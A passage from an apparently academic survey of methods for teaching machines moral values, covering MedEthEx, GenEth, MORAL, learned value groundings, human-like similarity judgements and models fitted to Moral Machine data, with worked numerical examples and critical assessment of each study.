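|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months, because the patient denies having cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery that could transform the patient's life, because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

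The correct answers came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the ethicist on the team. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. MedEthEx learned a principle from the four cases in the table, and that principle covered the other 14. Under this principle, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a great benefit.

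A weighted sum cannot reproduce even the four training cases. The antibiotic case requires three times the weight on autonomy to exceed four times the combined weight on harm and benefit. But the chemotherapy case requires that combined weight to exceed the weight on autonomy. Three times the autonomy weight would then have to exceed four times the autonomy weight, which is impossible if the weight is positive. The team had noticed that linear weights were not expressive enough, which was one reason they chose their learning method.

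### GenEth: how the program finds its conditions

The method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that are true of every positive example and of no negative one. A positive example is the better action's scores minus the worse action's scores, and a negative example is the reverse subtraction. Anderson and Anderson (2014) applied the method to other dilemmas in *GenEth*, including whether a car should take control from its driver.

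In the first driving case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Collision prevention doesn't distinguish the actions in either case, which leaves two duties:

| Example | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, positive | 0 | +2 |
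| Case 1, negative | 0 | −2 |
| Case 2, positive | +2 | −2 |
| Case 2, negative | −2 | +2 |

GenEth begins by requiring both differences to be at least −2, a condition every example meets. After the first case, it raises the minimum for autonomy to −1, which excludes the negative example and keeps the positive one. The second case's negative example still passes, because its autonomy difference is +2, so GenEth also raises the minimum for staying in lane to −1. Both negative examples now fail, but so does the second positive example, whose autonomy difference is −2. GenEth therefore adds an alternative condition, a difference of at least 1 for staying in lane, which only this example meets.

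Under the finished principle, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, or no worse on either duty. This completes the learning for these two cases, and anyone can check it by hand. GenEth can also trace each condition to the cases that produced it, so a user who doubts a verdict can look up the judgement behind it.

Four more cases introduced speeding and harm to people, and the principle grew to five alternative conditions. Under three of them, an action is preferable if it does better at a single duty: staying in lane, preventing collisions, or preventing harm to people. If someone steps into the road and the next lane is clear, staying in lane meets the first of these conditions and swerving meets the third, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six training cases set these two duties against each other. Anderson and Anderson expected further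 cases to refine the principle, and this one would force the program to tighten the condition about lanes. A reader can find the fault from the text alone, because any two conditions that are each sufficient can conflict. To find a similar fault in Guarini's network, someone would have to think of the right case and try it.

### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four dilemmas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on each question most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

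These figures overstate the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the principles were built to fit. One of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The other four ethicists' agreement is still some evidence in the program's favour, since they had not supplied the training verdicts. But in the driving dilemma only two of the eight questions were new, and one of those was about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit.

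The choice of dilemmas also made agreement likely. The programs learn only from cases on which ethicists agree, and Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't decide the others. Even so, the ethicists in the test disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma the team had used to train MedEthEx. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise two objections that a test with five ethicists can't settle: principles learned this way may not match the values people actually hold, and the method assumes that everyone has the same preferences.

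### The judgement that goes into the coding

These principles are readable because people made many of the moral decisions before the learning started. For MedEthEx, the team chose the three duties and the meaning of each score in advance. GenEth is more flexible because the ethicist can add features as new cases come up. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a feature that distinguishes them or score an existing one more finely.

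This is a partial answer to particularism, since it gives the program a way to take in exceptions nobody foresaw. But GenEth treats each feature as something always to be maximised or always to be minimised, and Dancy denies that features have a fixed direction. It also uses only the differences between two actions, so any circumstance they share has no effect on the verdict. Suppose that at a party the funnier of two remarks is better, and at a funeral the duller one is. If humour is the only feature, the two verdicts contradict each other. Adding "this is a funeral" as a feature doesn't help, because it is equally true of both remarks. The ethicist would have to add something like "respect for the mourners" and judge how far each remark violates it. The program would then get the verdict right, but only because a person had already identified what made the joke wrong.

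The autonomy score in MedEthEx has a similar role. The patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons gets the score for a fully autonomous decision, and the patient who denies having cancer doesn't. The team's criteria include freedom from "irrational fears or values that will likely change over time". Whether a refusal meets these criteria is often the hardest moral question in the case, and someone has to answer it before the program can apply its principle.

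The coding even affects what kind of rule will fit. If the team had scored respect for a fully autonomous decision at +10 instead of +2, and the ethicists' judgements had stayed the same, a weighted sum would have been enough. Weights of 1.4 for preventing harm, 0.6 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would then give the same verdict as the learned principle in all 18 cases.

The programs can still be useful. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) thinks that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence, partly because moral knowledge resists codification, but that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality. A hospital could reasonably agree on how to score refusals of treatment and publish the scoring guide next to the principle. Readers would need both, because they cannot tell from the principle alone which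 patients will count as capable of deciding for themselves.

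## Simulated agents that learn named values

MedEthEx and GenEth learned how to weigh duties against each other, but people first had to score every action on every duty. Other researchers have tried to learn those scores too, so that a program works out from examples what "helping" or "comfort" consists of, and then how much each matters to a particular person. They have mostly tested their methods on simulated people.

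Measuring the error in a learned value requires knowing the true one, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, therefore uses a simulated human whose answers come from a reward function the researchers chose. They can then measure exactly how well a program does by that function, without waiting for people to answer. Real people make mistakes, so the tests also include simulated humans with various kinds of irrationality.

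### MORAL: one reward function for each norm

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. The program learns what each norm looks like in practice from the demonstrations, and how much weight to give each norm when they conflict from the comparisons.

MORAL starts with a separate set of demonstrations for each norm, such as one from someone who helps people and one from someone who cleans. For each set, it trains two neural networks against each other. One imitates the demonstrator. The other learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the imitator's, and gives high scores to actions that look like the demonstrator's. As the imitation improves, the scoring network must detect finer differences. MORAL then uses the scoring network as the reward function for that norm, dividing its scores by the imitator's total score so that all the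 norms are on a similar scale.

The weights come next. MORAL treats every set of non-negative weights up to a fixed total size as equally plausible at the start, then repeats three steps:

1. It averages the plausible weights and trains a program for a while on the resulting weighted sum of rewards.
2. From the program's own runs, it picks two and asks an evaluator which is better. It looks for a pair where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights.
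3. It uses the Bradley–Terry rule to work out how likely that answer was under each set of weights, and makes the weights more or less plausible accordingly.

Suppose one run scores 1 on the main task and 3 on helping, and another scores 3 on the task and 1 on helping. With weights of 0.2 for the task and 0.8 for helping, the totals are 2.6 and 1.4, so an evaluator with those weights would choose the first run with probability 0.77. With the weights swapped, the probability is 0.23. If the evaluator chooses the first run, the weights that favour helping become 3.3 times as plausible as the swapped ones. A second answer like it raises this to 11 times, so a few well-chosen questions can be enough.

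### Emergency and Delivery

In Emergency, the simpler of the team's two test worlds, six people are lost on a 6-by-6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The program has 75 steps. It earns a hand-written reward for each step it spends at the extinguisher, but none for rescuing people. The norm of rescuing them comes from 50 demonstrations by another program, which the team had trained to save as many people as possible. In place of an evaluator, the team used a fixed rule to answer 25 questions, selecting the run that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

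The trained program saved 5.76 of the 6 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. With only 10 questions, it saved everyone but spent less time on the fire. The team also tested the method of Christiano and colleagues, which fits a single reward model to all the comparisons. After 1,000 questions, that method saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. This test favours MORAL, because the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward.

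The evaluator's rule puts people strictly first, which is usually hard to express as a weighted sum. It is possible here because nobody can spend more than 75 steps at the extinguisher, so a large enough weight on each rescue will always outweigh any time spent there.

The Delivery task has a harder conflict between goals. A program has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages, help people or clean dirty tiles, and it breaks a vase whenever it steps on one. Delivering has a hand-written reward. One set of demonstrations comes from a program that helps people and the other from a program that cleans, and both try to avoid the vases. The simulated evaluator has a target ratio for the three activities, such as 3:1:1, and picks whichever of two runs is closer to it. Peschl and colleagues tried every ratio made from the numbers 1 to 3, again with 25 questions for each ratio.

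The team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the program's mix equals the target, and most of the programs ended up near 0. This measure depends only on proportions, so a program that makes nine deliveries, helps three people and cleans three tiles scores the same as one that manages three, one and one. The team therefore also compared the amounts and found that, for most of the programs, no other program did better at one activity without doing worse at another. But the match depended on consistent answers. When the team replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the mismatch rose sharply.

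The evaluator's ratio did not include vases. The programs could still learn to avoid them, because both demonstrators had, but they broke more vases as the weight on delivery grew. In another test, the team removed the delivery reward and had the evaluator always choose the run that broke more vases. Breakages still fell during training, because both learned rewards were higher when vases stayed intact, and so was any mixture of them. This protects against malicious evaluators, but as Peschl and colleagues point out, it works only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. If all the demonstrators shared a bad habit, even an honest evaluator couldn't remove it by answering questions.

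### Groundings and value systems

MORAL learns a norm from whoever demonstrates it, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of value names and ask experts which of two courses of action serves each value better. From the answers they learn each value's grounding, a function that scores how well a situation or course of action serves that value. An agent's value system combines these scores into an overall preference, and the team assumes it does so with a weighted sum. All agents share the same groundings, but their weights differ.

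In the team's example, a driver can go through the city or take the highway. The city route is quicker but burns more fuel, and it scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so they take the slower road despite caring more about time. The weights also depend on the units of the scores. If the efficiency scores were twice as large, equal weights would produce the same totals, and the same driver would appear to care about both values equally. Someone reading the weights therefore needs the groundings too, both to predict the driver's choice and to judge how much each value matters to them.

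Learning a grounding requires knowing how much more efficient the city route is, not just that it is more efficient, because a weighted sum depends on the size of the difference. The team therefore labels each comparison with a number between 0 and 1, computed by putting the two true scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The two routes' efficiency scores differ by 0.3, which gives a label of 0.57. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these labels. If it reproduces all of them exactly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the examples, its scores for those examples differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Real people can't supply labels this precise, so the team suggests having them rate each option on a scale and converting the ratings into labels.

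The program learns the weights from the agent's behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. It adjusts them until an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation as often as the observed agent does.

### Firefighters and routes

The team's first test uses a burning high-rise scenario from *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025), which proposes simulations for teaching human firefighters their department's values. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. With 10,000 comparisons per value, the learned groundings ranked pairs of action sequences the same way as the true ones about 99% of the time, whatever weights the team used to combine them. The program also inferred the weights almost perfectly,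 giving 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

The other test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned groundings gave the right ranking every time. But the network's only inputs were the fuel use, discomfort and travel time of each road, so all it had to learn was which input went with which name. The inferred weights also reproduced every simulated driver's routes, apart from ties. Yet some of the weights were wrong:

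| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Correctly predicted preferences between random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about fuel at all, but anyone reading the inferred weights would think sustainability made up 15% of their values. This happens because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights explain the same routes. The inferred rewards are still not unique, even though this model is easy to read.

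The mistake would matter if the correlation no longer held. Suppose the city opened a road that saved this driver one unit of time but required four more units of fuel, with the same comfort. The driver would take it, for a gain of 0.67. Under the inferred weights, the road would be a loss of 0.145 (0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145).

Good predictions can also hide a poor grounding. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) used better-or-worse answers and sorted simulated agents into groups with similar weights. In a driving world with the values achievement, safety and comfort, their system predicted 91% of the agents' overall preferences but only 75% of their judgments about which trip was more comfortable. Comfort was the weakest part of the model, but an evaluator who checked only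 the overall predictions would have no reason to suspect this.

### Which actions count as alike

A program can apply a learned value to a new action only by treating that action as similar to ones it already knows. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether programs learn people's values faster, and do less harm while learning, if their judgments of which actions are similar match people's. They imagined a robot assistant that is penalized for stealing candy. Ideally, the robot would learn from this one mistake to avoid similar harmful actions without trying them.

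In the simplest case they analyse, a program knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to predict the score of a third. If the similarity between the known actions is p, and the new action has a similarity of g to each of them, the prediction is

g × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose two kinds of theft each score 40 points below neutral and have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. If people judge a third kind of theft to have a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, its predicted score is 0.8 × (−80) / 1.6 = −40. A program that uses 0.4 instead of 0.8 predicts only −20 and is more likely to try the theft.

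Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations in which they gave each action a morality score and computed the similarities from those scores. They then corrupted some of the similarities before passing them to a learner. In more than 2,300 runs with three types of learner, learners given more accurate similarities learned faster and took fewer immoral actions. Accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.61 to −0.74 with the number of steps the learner needed before it reliably chose the best action, and of −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral actions. Learners with badly corrupted similarities did worse than a method that ignores similarity. The link between accuracy and performance is hardly surprising, because the uncorrupted similarities were computed from the morality scores.

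The experiment with human data is a better test. The team wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality or one of nine other qualities. The team also obtained similarities from 20 language models for all 1,225 pairs. They compared each model's similarities with people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

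A simple learner then used each model's similarities to learn the human ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from 10 actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It learned from 25 of the 50 actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. On these new actions, learners with more human-like similarities made more moral choices. The human-likeness of the similarities had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality score and −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those rated below 50).

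The result for safety during learning is less clear. More human-like similarities went with higher average morality scores (0.36) but also with slightly more bad actions (0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners took more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer that people considered terrible. If so, they were safer in the sense that matters most, and counting bad actions is too crude a measure of safety. The human data give no result for learning speed because every run had the same number of steps.

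The correlations come from only 20 models, which differ in many ways, so something other than similarity could explain them. The team therefore gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. In another check, they replaced the human similarities with ones based on the length of each description. In the test on new actions, a learner with these length-based similarities took 438 bad actions, compared with 18 for a learner with the human similarities.

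Similarity may matter less for today's models. When the team let nine chatbots of the time choose actions directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, which left little room for improvement.

### Simulated answers and real ones

A simulated evaluator usually applies its reward function without error, but real evaluators can do worse or better. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But human answers worked better with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer robots standing upright. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human and simulated answers gave similar results in most games, but human answers were clearly worse in three, partly because people tried to guide the program by rewarding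 intermediate steps and the reward model learned the wrong goal. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one method performed much worse on simulated labels than on human ones.

These comparisons were possible because games and simulated robots come with a score. Moral values have no such score, so it is harder to know how well success with simulated people predicts success with real people. In the firefighter and road tests, the agents combined their values the way the learner assumed. A method that fails under those conditions is unlikely to work on people, but one that succeeds may still fail on someone who reasons differently, such as the ethicists behind MedEthEx, whose verdicts no weighted sum could reproduce. Delivery is a harder test in this respect because its evaluator judges by ratios, while MORAL assumes a weighted sum.

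Labels can also come from published material. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. With the characters' names removed, their best model identified whose behaviour a sentence described with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a group of 20 people. The test measured agreement with what the strip's writers considered proper, so the result doesn't show that the model judges conduct better than people do.

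### Names and what they measure

In all the experiments with named values, the researchers chose the names before the learning started. If a value is missing from the list, the method attributes its effects to the listed values. In the road model, for example, a driver who takes a detour to avoid a school would appear to care about comfort. The method also assumes that people broadly agree on what each name means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since "fairness" can mean an equal workload to one person and balanced give and take to another.

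A component can also measure something other than its name suggests. The "help" reward in Delivery measures how closely an action resembles those of a program that helped people, in the kinds of situations seen in training. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a program from scratch on a reward learned this way, which suggests that the reward was tied to the behaviour of the original imitator. In the road model, the "comfort" component gives fast roads the worst scores and residential streets the best, so many drivers would dispute its label.

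In the firefighter model, the team describes evacuating people as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But the published formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge, where knowledge is 0 if poor and 1 if good. In a moderate fire (intensity 2), evacuating a familiar building therefore scores 0.5, while evacuating an unfamiliar one scores 0.6. The second minus sign may be a misprint. If it isn't, the program learned the mistake as part of the true value, and the accuracy figures could not reveal it because they compare the learned function with the same formula. A firefighter who read the formula could spot the problem if someone had explained what the numbers stood for.

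## A mass survey: simple rules and a neural network on the Moral Machine data

When researchers study real people instead of simulated ones, they can only check how well a learned rule predicts choices. To do that, they need a lot of choices and some idea of how predictable those choices are. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, supplied enough data to try this.

### The dilemmas and the visitors

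In every dilemma on the Moral Machine website, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. Visitors see drawings of both outcomes and click on the one they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

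Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including girls, old men, female doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The site generates dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: male and female, young and old, fit and large, high and low status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. The site also randomly varies which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These combinations make about 26 million possible dilemmas.

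The team measured each preference as the difference between the probability of saving one side and the probability of saving the other. For age the difference was 0.49, so people saved the young side about three times out of four. Preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also strong. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

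The participants were self-selected. The team launched the site in June 2016, hoping it would spread, and offered visitors a summary of their choices to share with friends. Awad and colleagues think their sample is close to the tech-savvy people who might buy a driverless car early, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether people took the game seriously and what happened when someone got bored halfway through.

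### From votes to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that could decide for a car. It works in four steps:

1. Collect pairwise comparisons from each voter.
2. Fit a weighted sum to each voter's answers. It has 23 features, mostly counts of the character types. The method is nearly the same as with the Bradley–Terry rule, but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.
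3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

Averaging in advance saves time, because a car can't consult a million models in a split second. It also seems to avoid the old problem that different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the votes follow the averaged model, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under every common voting rule.

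A vote among the individual models can still produce a different choice from their average. Suppose two voters' scores put outcome A ahead by 1 point, and a third voter's scores put outcome B ahead by 3. On average, B leads by a third of a point, so the system chooses B. But A has an 84% chance of getting each of the first two votes and a 0.1% chance of getting the third. Its expected share of the vote is 56%, so A would win an election. Such cases were rare in 3,000 test dilemmas, where the average weights agreed with a simulated election 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

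These figures show that the averaging loses little, but not that the system chooses what the voters would have chosen, because the voters in the simulated election were fitted models too. Each model has 23 weights fitted to about 14 answers, and many different sets of weights will usually fit so few answers perfectly. In a test with invented voters and only ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

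### Borrowing from the group

Another way to cope with few answers is to assume that people in the same group resemble each other. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, reduced the characters and circumstances to 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". They assumed that each person's weights vary around a group norm according to a normal distribution. The model learns the norm, the spread and the links between weights at the same time. An example of such a link is that a group that values infants highly will probably value pregnant women highly too.

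As a simplified example, suppose the group's average weight on children is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between members. One member's answers suggest a weight of 3, but with a variance of 1 because they gave so few. The model averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, so its estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4. This correction is sensible for most people, but it makes someone whose weight really is 3 appear much more conventional than they are.

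Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight answers per person and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as they increased the sample from 4 people to 128, and the model did better than both a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person separately. Response times from a sample of 1,727 Americans also supported the model. People took longer over dilemmas that it rated as close to even, although it used no timing data.

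Sivill asks why a society's moral weights should follow a normal distribution, clustered around one central value. In a country split into two camps, the "group norm" could be a position that hardly anyone holds. Kim and colleagues don't propose a way to combine people's views into one decision, and refer readers to Noothigattu and colleagues for that.

### Three formulas and a network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, wanted to know how much a readable rule misses. They took the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and looked for a single rule that predicts the choices of everyone together. They started with three formulas for the value of saving one side:

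- **Utilitarian:** value = Σ uᵢlᵢ, where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the weight of each.
- **Deontological:** value = Σ λₘfₘ, where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the principle's weight. The two principles penalise a side if the car would have to swerve to save it, or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally.
- **Hybrid:** value = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ, with 22 weights in total.

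The Bradley–Terry rule converts the difference between the two sides' values into a probability. For comparison, the team trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters. Its 42 inputs describe the dilemma completely: 20 character counts for each side, the side the car is heading for, and the crossing signal. The network can combine these inputs in any way that improves its predictions.

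The team trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of individual decisions that a model predicts correctly. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen decision to save the left side higher than a randomly chosen decision to save the right, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
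| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Looking up how people voted on the same dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The last row is a rough upper limit on accuracy. People disagree, so even looking up the vote on each dilemma and predicting the majority choice gets about one decision in five wrong. The true limit is probably lower, because the lookup includes the decisions it predicts. For example, if only one person answered a dilemma, the lookup is always right.

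The network did badly on small samples, while the formulas were already close to their final accuracy. In the team's preliminary study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), which used 12,478,340 decisions, the network overtook the formulas only at around 100,000 decisions. With all the data, the network reached 77.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.845, compared with 76.3% and 0.826 for the equivalent of the Hybrid.

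An average difference of about one percentage point over millions of dilemmas can matter, because the Hybrid was badly wrong about some of them.

### Why the network is a better guide than the data

The obvious way to find a rule's mistakes is to list the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from what people chose. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a large dataset this mostly turns up noise. Let f be the true share of people who would save the left side, g the rule's prediction and y the share observed, which is f plus random noise ε with an average of 0 and a variance of σ². The gap between data and rule is then

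y − g = (f − g) + ε

Squaring this gives (f − g)² + 2ε(f − g) + ε². The middle term averages out to zero because the noise is unrelated to the rule's error, which leaves

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

So the expected squared gap to the data equals the true squared gap plus the noise variance. If the network's prediction f̂ replaces the data, the result is

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

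The last two terms depend on the network's error, f̂ − f, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The team argues that once these terms add up to less than σ², the gap to the network is a better guide to the true gap than the gap to the data is.

Suppose the rule is wrong by 0.10 in one dilemma and exactly right in another, and about 25 people answered each. The noise in the data then has a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 and a variance of 0.01. The expected squared gap between the rule and the data is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in the first dilemma and 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 in the second, so the wrong prediction looks only twice as bad as the perfect one. Now suppose the network is typically off by 0.02, in a direction unrelated to the rule's error. The expected squared gaps between the rule and the network are 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0104 and 0.0004, a ratio of 26 to 1. Noise is even more of a problem when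 many dilemmas are ranked by their gap to the data. Among 10,000 dilemmas where the rule is exactly right, about 27 will show a gap of more than 0.30 by chance, and all of them will rank above the real error of 0.10.

The largest gap between the Hybrid's predictions and the data came from a dilemma with a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive in the car's path, and a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, while the Hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The team found 44 similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of people facing the same number of pets, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. They concluded that the data for this dilemma were noisy and that the rule should not be changed to fit them.

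They are surely right not to trust the figure, but random variation can't explain it. If the true share were 16.8%, the share in a sample of 649 people would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the recorded share is more than 50 standard deviations away. A recording error, or one person or program answering repeatedly, seems much more likely. The comparison with the network still revealed the problem, because the network draws on similar dilemmas.

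The drawback is that if people really did treat one particular combination of characters differently from all similar ones, the network would probably smooth that exception away too, and the method would treat it as noise. Particularists, who expect moral judgement to be full of exceptions, would object to this. A simple way to check a single suspicious dilemma is to put it to new people.

The network can also reveal a mistake in the rule only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If the two made identical predictions, the gap between them would be zero everywhere, however wrong both were. The team's inequality would still hold, so it doesn't guarantee that the comparison is informative. In practice, the team waited until the network predicted choices better than the rule did.

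### Adding what the rule missed

The team calls its method Scientific Regret Minimization because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided against a rule. In the preliminary study, one such error involved a pregnant woman crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat crossing legally on the other side. The rule estimated a 41.1% chance that people would save the woman, and the network estimated 79.7%. In fact, 77.9% of people saved her. The rule's estimate was too low because its penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve added up to more than the difference between the values it assigned to a woman and a cat.

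Giving every human a higher weight would have corrected this prediction, but it would also have changed the predictions for dilemmas with three people on one side and two on the other. The team therefore added a feature that applies only when humans face animals. They added one for old against young for similar reasons, and then the site's other four contrasts. Repeating the process three more times gave these results on the larger dataset:

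| Features added | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (Hybrid) | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| The site's six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Further contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and finer age groups | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Combinations of two conditions, such as a contrast and a crossing signal | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| For comparison: neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

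The finished rule matches the network's accuracy and closes about five sixths of the gap in AUC. Giving the network the six contrasts as extra inputs improved its predictions on small samples but made almost no difference on large ones, presumably because the network had already learned the contrasts by itself. An automatic search did worse than the team. It started from 1,562 features, including all combinations of two or three inputs, discarded the ones that didn't matter, and ended with 75.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.819.

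Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict if a model has structured features to work with. Such features were unusually easy to find in the Moral Machine data, because forty-two numbers contained everything that visitors knew about a dilemma, and the six contrasts were already part of the program that generated the dilemmas. Video clips and chatbot replies don't come with a list of features. People also had to inspect the errors and name what the errors had in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates part of this work by using a language model to propose the revisions.

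### Reading 211 weights

The team describes its final rule as entirely interpretable. It has 211 weights, each with a name, and anyone with a calculator can work out its verdicts. Suppose the car is heading for a man, there is a dog on the other side, and there is no crossing signal:

| Feature | Contribution to saving the man |
|---|---|
| Weight of a man minus weight of a dog | 0.339 − 0.333 = 0.006 |
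| The car must swerve to save him | −0.427 |
| A human faces an animal | +1.034 |
| The car is heading for the human | +0.828 |
| Total | 1.441 |

The logistic function converts this total into a probability of 81%, and on the website 79% of people saved the man. If a criminal takes the man's place, the criminal's lower weight and two more features reduce the total to −0.145, which gives a probability of 46%, compared with an actual figure of 44%.

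The rule is much harder to understand from reading the list. Someone who read only the character weights would think that people value a dog about as much as a man and more than an old man, whose weight is 0.271. Crossing legally has a weight of −0.653 for humans who face animals, which looks like a penalty for obeying the law until the reader adds the general weight of 1.115 for a favourable signal.

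Some of the weights are also arbitrary. The car is always heading for either the humans or the animals, so the general weight for preferring humans is redundant with the separate weights for these two situations. Someone could set the general weight to 0, raise "car heading for humans" from 0.828 to 1.862 and lower "car heading for animals" from −0.207 to −1.241, and every prediction would stay the same. An evaluator therefore can't tell from one weight how much people care about something, even though every weight is visible.

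### Three effects, tested on new people

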